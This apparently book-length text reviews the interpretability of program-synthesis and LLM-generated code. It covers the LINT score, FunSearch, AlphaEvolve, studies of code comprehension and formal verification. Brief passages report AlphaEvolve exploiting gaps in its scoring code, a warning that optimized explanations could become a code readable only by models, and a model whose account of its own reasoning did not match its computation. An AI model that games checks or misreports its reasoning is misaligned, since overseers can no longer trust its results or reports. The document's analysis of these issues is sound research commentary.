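When Bashir and colleagues looked at such policies in 2023, they found that researchers usually printed a few programs and declared them interpretable, and that nobody had evaluated the claim systematically. They suggest that proper studies are rare because they need participants who know both the application and programming. Their substitute, the LINT score, uses three copies of a language model, in their case GPT-4:

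1. One copy explains the program in everyday language, without going through it line by line.
2. Another checks the explanation for programming jargon, and rejects it if it finds any.
3. The last copy rebuilds the program from the explanation alone.

If B(π, π′) measures how similarly an original program π and its reconstruction π′ behave, the score for n programs is:

```
LINT = (1/n) · Σ B(π, π′)
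```

The model reconstructs each program five times, and the best reconstruction counts. The idea is that if a program has a clear purpose, it should be possible to describe it in words and rebuild it from that description.

Bashir and colleagues tested the score on programs they expected to be hard to understand. GPT-4 perfectly rebuilt every plainly written C program for ten familiar problems, such as sorting or computing factorials, but failed on every matching entry from a contest for deliberately obscure code.

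They then took 20 synthesized policies for MicroRTS, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build and fight. To each they added lines that don't affect its behaviour. This table shows how often the reconstruction chose the same action as the original program, and how often it got the same result against ten opponents:

| Program given to GPT-4 | Same action | Same result |
|---|---|---|
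| Original | 94% | 84% |
| With 10 useless lines | 87% | 71% |
| With 23 useless lines | 73% | 49% |
| For comparison: another of the 20 policies, picked at random | 73% | 62% |

With 23 useless lines added, the explanation was no better than a random choice among the other policies. These lines are harder to remove than the spare gates in a circuit. One of them does nothing only because a single type of unit in MicroRTS can gather resources, so a tool that deletes unused code would need the game's rules to detect it.

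A reader also needs to know the game to predict what a policy will do. In one reconstruction, GPT-4 moved the order to train workers out of an inner loop. The program behaves as before, even though the order seems to lose its priority, because at the start of the game the player can't yet afford or build anything that would compete with the workers.

Bashir and colleagues list several weaknesses of their score. GPT-4 may have far more information about strategy games than a program's intended readers, or less about an unusual language. They also warn against training a synthesizer to maximize the score, because the explanations might become a code that only language models can use. In addition, a model given the description "computes factorials" can write such a program from memory, whatever the original looked like. The test also relies on the assumption that obscure code is less interpretable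 to people, which was not checked with human readers.

*Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that compared the judgement of language models with what people learned. In the trial, an ILP system learned a strategy for finding the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit. The best test is the one that comes closest to halving the list of suspect gates. With eight suspects, a test that splits them four and four yields one bit of information, while a test that separates one from the other seven yields only 0.54 bits. Language models turned the learned logic programs into plain-English explanations. Three language models, two of which had also written explanations, then graded them. The researchers checked the highest-rated explanations for errors and chose among them.

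Of the 144 people in the analysis, 40 practised without explanations, 62 received the explanations from the language models, and 42 received short ones that an expert had written. Everyone then chose tests for new circuits, for a similar problem with blocked water pipes, and for finding a number in an ordered list. The planned analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three tasks. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first attempt, those with the expert's explanations chose clearly better tests for the circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating.

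The language models got the ranking wrong. They also rated the explanations from the earlier experiments on games and sorting poorly, though some had demonstrably helped people, and rated the longer, more polished ones that helped nobody here more highly. Ai and colleagues think the extra length was the problem, because reading the explanation took more effort than the task itself. This result doesn't refute LINT, which doesn't rely on a model's opinion. But a language model doesn't tire of a long explanation as a person does, and Bashir and colleagues still regard studies with people as the gold standard.

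## Programs written by large language models

A spreadsheet user can now ask a large language model for a program and explain in words what five examples leave open, such as that "van" belongs to the surname. The model might write this in Python:

```
def surname_and_initial(full_name):
    # Keep particles such as "van" with the surname.
    words = full_name.split()
    start = len(words) - 1
    while start > 1 and words[start - 1].lower() in ["van", "von", "de"]:
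        start = start - 1
    return " ".join(words[start:]) + ", " + words[0][0] + "."
```

This program turns "Vincent van Gogh" into "van Gogh, V." and still gets the five original names right. Someone who can't follow every line can learn its purpose from the function's name and the comment. The earlier program, built from Concat and SubStr, had neither.

Large language models don't need most of the preparation that went into the earlier synthesizers, such as designing a language for editing names, building a network that can read the examples and generating millions of practice tasks. The same model can also write a sorting routine. The Python program treats two kinds of name differently, which Parisotto and colleagues' language didn't allow.

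A program that fits the examples can still be wrong on the next name, and this one turns "Plato" into "Plato, P." Someone has to test candidates and reject the bad ones, and the network that writes them is as opaque as before. A Python program can also run forever, whereas programs in the string language always finished because they had no loops. Reading Python requires knowing far more than the string language's handful of operations, although many people already know it.

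### Program search with a score

Readable programs have perhaps their best chance in program search, where researchers often look at the result because they hope to learn from it. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced a system of this kind called FunSearch. The user supplies code that scores any candidate, and usually a skeleton, which is a working program with one important function left to improve. FunSearch then repeats these steps:

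1. Choose two earlier versions of the function, favouring high scores and short texts.
2. Put them in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, followed by the heading of a new, empty version.
3. Have a language model write the new version.
4. Run it and compute its score.
5. Discard it if it fails or takes too long. Otherwise, store it for later prompts.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that the search does not get stuck on one idea. Every four hours it deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each from a good program in one of the remaining ones.

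Romera-Paredes and colleagues sampled about a million programs from an existing language model, which they did not train on their problems. Older methods for evolving programs changed them at random, and people had to design suitable kinds of change for each problem. A language model has already learned from human code which kinds of change are sensible.

One of the problems concerns cap sets. Take all lists of n entries in which every entry is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these lists in which no three add up to zero in every position, counting 3 as 0. For n = 2 the largest has four members, such as 00, 01, 10 and 11. The skeleton builds a cap set like this:

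```
S = an empty collection
for each list x, from the highest priority(x) to the lowest:
    if no two members of S add up to zero with x:
        add x to S
score = the size of S
```

FunSearch changes only the function `priority`, which determines the order in which the skeleton tries the lists. For n = 8, FunSearch found a cap set containing 512 of the 6,561 lists, larger than any known before. Only four of 140 runs produced a cap set of this size.

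### A symmetry found by reading

For large n, the largest cap set in n dimensions has roughly Cⁿ members, and mathematicians knew that C was between 2.2180 and 2.756. They raise the lower bound by finding admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch wrote a priority function for lists of 12 entries, and this function produced a better admissible set that raised the bound to 2.2184.

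Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the code and noticed that it handled the 12 positions in four groups of three, with positions 0, 4 and 8 in one group, 1, 5 and 9 in the next, and so on. They suspected a symmetry and confirmed that rotating the entries within any group leaves the admissible set unchanged. They restricted the search to sets with this kind of symmetry, which left far fewer possibilities and made longer lists feasible. With lists of 24 entries, the lower figure rose to 2.2202. About four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had read the program.

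This is better evidence of understanding than printing a program and calling it "interpretable", because the readers inferred something from the text, checked it and used it. However, they were experts reading a short function, and they didn't need to predict everything it would do. Reading the final set itself would also have been much harder, since it has 237,984 members and the program that generates it takes only a few lines.

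FunSearch also produced readable rules for packing items into bins as they arrive. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. Several of FunSearch's programs do this only if the item leaves almost no gap, and otherwise choose a bin with more room to spare. On simulated problems with 100,000 items, a FunSearch rule used 0.03% more bins than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for best fit. The researchers added the helpful comments in the published program by hand.

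### Programs that search for the answer

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe as a substantial enhancement of FunSearch, follows the same loop on a larger scale:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | one function of up to 10 to 20 lines | whole files of up to hundreds of lines |
| **Language** | Python | any |
| **Programs it draws from the language model** | millions | thousands |
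| **Time to score one program** | up to 20 minutes | hours, on many machines |

Its prompts can include a written explanation of the problem, relevant papers and the scores of earlier attempts. The language model usually replies with edits, each giving a passage to find and its replacement. Users can also have a language model grade the programs for simplicity and add that grade to the score. This may favour readable programs, but only if the model's grades match what the people reading the programs would consider simple.

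One of AlphaEvolve's programs helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. AlphaEvolve's developer, Google DeepMind (2025), calls the program simple and lists interpretability and predictability among its advantages.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and got programs that were much harder to read. They mostly used what they call search mode, in which a program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to look for something better than the best answer so far, rather than constructing the answer directly. It may try millions of possibilities in that time. Early programs tend to search broadly and later ones to make small refinements, so the final answer often comes from a chain of specialized programs.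 Georgiev and colleagues write that these programs "can not easily be interpreted". People can still study the answer itself, and one answer inspired a paper by Terence Tao, a mathematician on the team.

In generalizer mode, AlphaEvolve has to write one program that works for every size of a problem. This led to an explicit formula for small sets of points in a type of three-dimensional grid that contain a line in every direction. Deep Think, another Google system, proved that the formula works, and a third system, AlphaProof, translated the proof into Lean. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted an interpretable program, they showed AlphaEvolve earlier solutions only for small sizes, because less data seemed to encourage more fundamental ideas.

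Both modes can use the same language model and the same programming language. Their programs differ in readability largely because they are scored differently. A program that has to work at every problem size is more likely to express a rule than one that only has to find one good answer, which can be any mixture of tricks. People may still have to simplify the result. For a related problem, AlphaEvolve's first construction used complicated surfaces that Deep Think had trouble analysing, and the researchers found a better one after simplifying it by hand.

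People using AlphaEvolve no longer have to design a programming language, but they still have to specify exactly what they want in the scoring code. In some problems, a condition had to hold everywhere but the code checked it only at selected points, and AlphaEvolve found solutions that exploited the gaps. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting what they asked for.

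### How well people understand generated code

Even short programs written by large language models can be difficult for beginners to understand. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners showed that they understood the generated code in only 52 of 160 tasks, or 32.5%. When they had understood the description of what the code should do, they still failed to understand the code 58% of the time. Half the tasks contained code with mistakes, which made the code harder to understand.

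Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested 35 students, academic staff and professional developers. Each person wrote one short Java program alone and another with a language model, and read only the description of a third. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the two finished programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participants to find them:

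| | Written alone | Written with a language model | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Errors found** | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| **Average time on the search** | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| **Adjusted time per error found** | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |

Errors were easier to find in programs written without the model, partly because participants remembered the code. They said they remembered the original code for 59% of the errors they found in these programs, compared with 34% in programs written with the model. Using the model saved about ten minutes of programming, far more than the extra time needed to find errors. But participants who relied on it heavily and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

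The last column may be the best guide to what happens when a person reviews a program that an AI agent has written alone. A language model wrote two of the three ready-made solutions. The participants missed a third of the errors, although each task involved writing only one method, a single named piece of a program. Errors would probably be harder to find in a larger program.

Oertel and colleagues also review earlier experiments, with mixed results. When Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website, those who used a coding agent later answered questions about their own code substantially worse than those who used a chatbot. In a study of 21 participants, Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in comprehension between people who worked with AI and those who worked without it.

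### Comments that don't match the code

A comment can help only if it describes the code accurately. According to the comment in the Python program above, the code keeps particles with the surname, but it recognizes only three particles and turns "Juan de la Cruz" into "Cruz, J." A language model's account of its own reasoning can be wrong too. Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a 1, but researchers couldn't find that step in its computation.

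Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested how such comments affect people. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a condition is false. One of their examples concerns a function that reports whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. A language model wrote an assertion that amounts to this:

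```
if the function answers yes:
    some pair of unequal numbers must be closer than the threshold
```

The condition fails for the list 2, 2. The function correctly returns yes, but the assertion skips the pair because the two numbers are equal. The assertion also checks nothing when the function returns no.

In the main experiment, 86 Python programmers each judged ten assertions. They judged 74% of the correct assertions correctly but only 49% of the incorrect ones, no better than guessing. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases. In a follow-up study, ten developers thought aloud and often compared parts of the assertion with the function's description. This comparison can show that each part looks relevant without revealing a case where the whole condition fails.

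Some assertions came with a comment. One comment described its assertion as checking that a result contained all the elements common to two lists. The assertion actually checked that everything in the result was common to both lists and in order, so it would accept a result with an element missing. Comments gave no overall benefit. Poor comments lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% compared with accurate ones. They also raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Newer models may write better ones, but the remaining mistakes may be no easier to notice, especially beside a plausible comment.

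### More code than anyone can read

A large project may be impossible to read as a whole even if each function is as clear as the one for surnames. At ten seconds a line, reading a million lines would take about 2,800 hours, well over a year of full-time work. A reader also has to remember how the parts affect one another, since a line can be correct only because of something in another file, much as AlphaDev's sorting fragment depended on an earlier step.

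*Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents had written almost all the code in a large proportion of the new projects it sampled. Such projects may contain code that nobody has read.

Duplicated code makes these programs harder to maintain. If two functions each contain the list of surname particles and someone adds "de la" to only one, the program will treat the same name in two ways. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, gave agents series of related requests in real projects, 3,000 in all. By the fifth request, 50.8% of the series contained duplicated logic. As they went on, the agents explored the existing code less and reused less of their own earlier work. Their success on tests barely changed, so the tests did not reveal the duplication.

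However, AI code isn't always more repetitive than human code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found substantially more duplication in files written by people, where 27.57% of lines were duplicates, mostly of lines in other files. The AI files had more comments and slightly more repeated fragments per file (0.504 compared with 0.448). These findings and those of Ma and colleagues can both be right, because Ma and colleagues followed agents as their work accumulated, while the larger survey compared existing files.

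*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) examined 37,623 proposed changes to software projects, 33,596 from five commercial coding agents and the rest from people, and followed the accepted changes for 90 days. The agents differed more from one another than from people on several measures of quality and later maintenance.

### Proofs in place of reading

If people can't read all the code, they can ask for a proof that it has the properties they need. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) prefers this to having people review AI-generated code. A language model may write many faulty proofs, but a small checking program rejects them and the model tries again. People don't have to understand the accepted proof to rely on it. In the extreme case, Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) takes 13 million lines of Lean to prove a theorem that fits on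 one line.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem that applied formal verification to 123 open-source libraries. The work began with fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many inputs to see whether it crashes, but check only the inputs tried. Claude proved that 239 of these programs finish normally on every input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026).

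According to OpenNET's Russian news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proofs for the proof checker Rocq. At ten seconds a line, one person would need 250 years of full-time work to read them. While writing the proofs, Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

The proofs apply to the compiled code, the instructions that a processor carries out. This removes the need to trust the compiler that translated the source code, an advantage that Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, also gives for a similar project. But anyone relying on the proofs for the 123 libraries still has to trust several things:

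- Rocq accepts only valid proofs.
- The mathematical model of the RISC-V processor and the Linux system matches the real ones. A library compiled for another processor has different instructions, which these proofs don't cover.
- The fuzz tests use the parts of the library that matter to the user.
- Finishing without a crash is enough for the user's purpose.

The last condition often isn't met. The spreadsheet program that gave 38 as the country code for +386 didn't crash, and a proof that it never crashes would not rule out the mistake. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as conflicts with the often unwritten rules for how software should behave, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automatic tools detect. Someone has to write those rules down before a proof can exclude such bugs.

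*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the compiled code of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including one that protects past messages if an attacker later steals a key. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for the processor, which a person could read in about 72 hours. The proofs themselves run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean and would take nine years to read at the same speed.

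Those 26,000 lines have to be right, because Lean checks only that the proofs follow from them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that choosing the specification and the model of the system becomes the difficult part as proofs get easier to produce. The assertions that Kaufman and colleagues showed to programmers were small specifications, and the programmers recognized only half of the wrong ones. The engineers who approve a specification for Signal have more expertise and more time, but they have much more to check than a single assertion.
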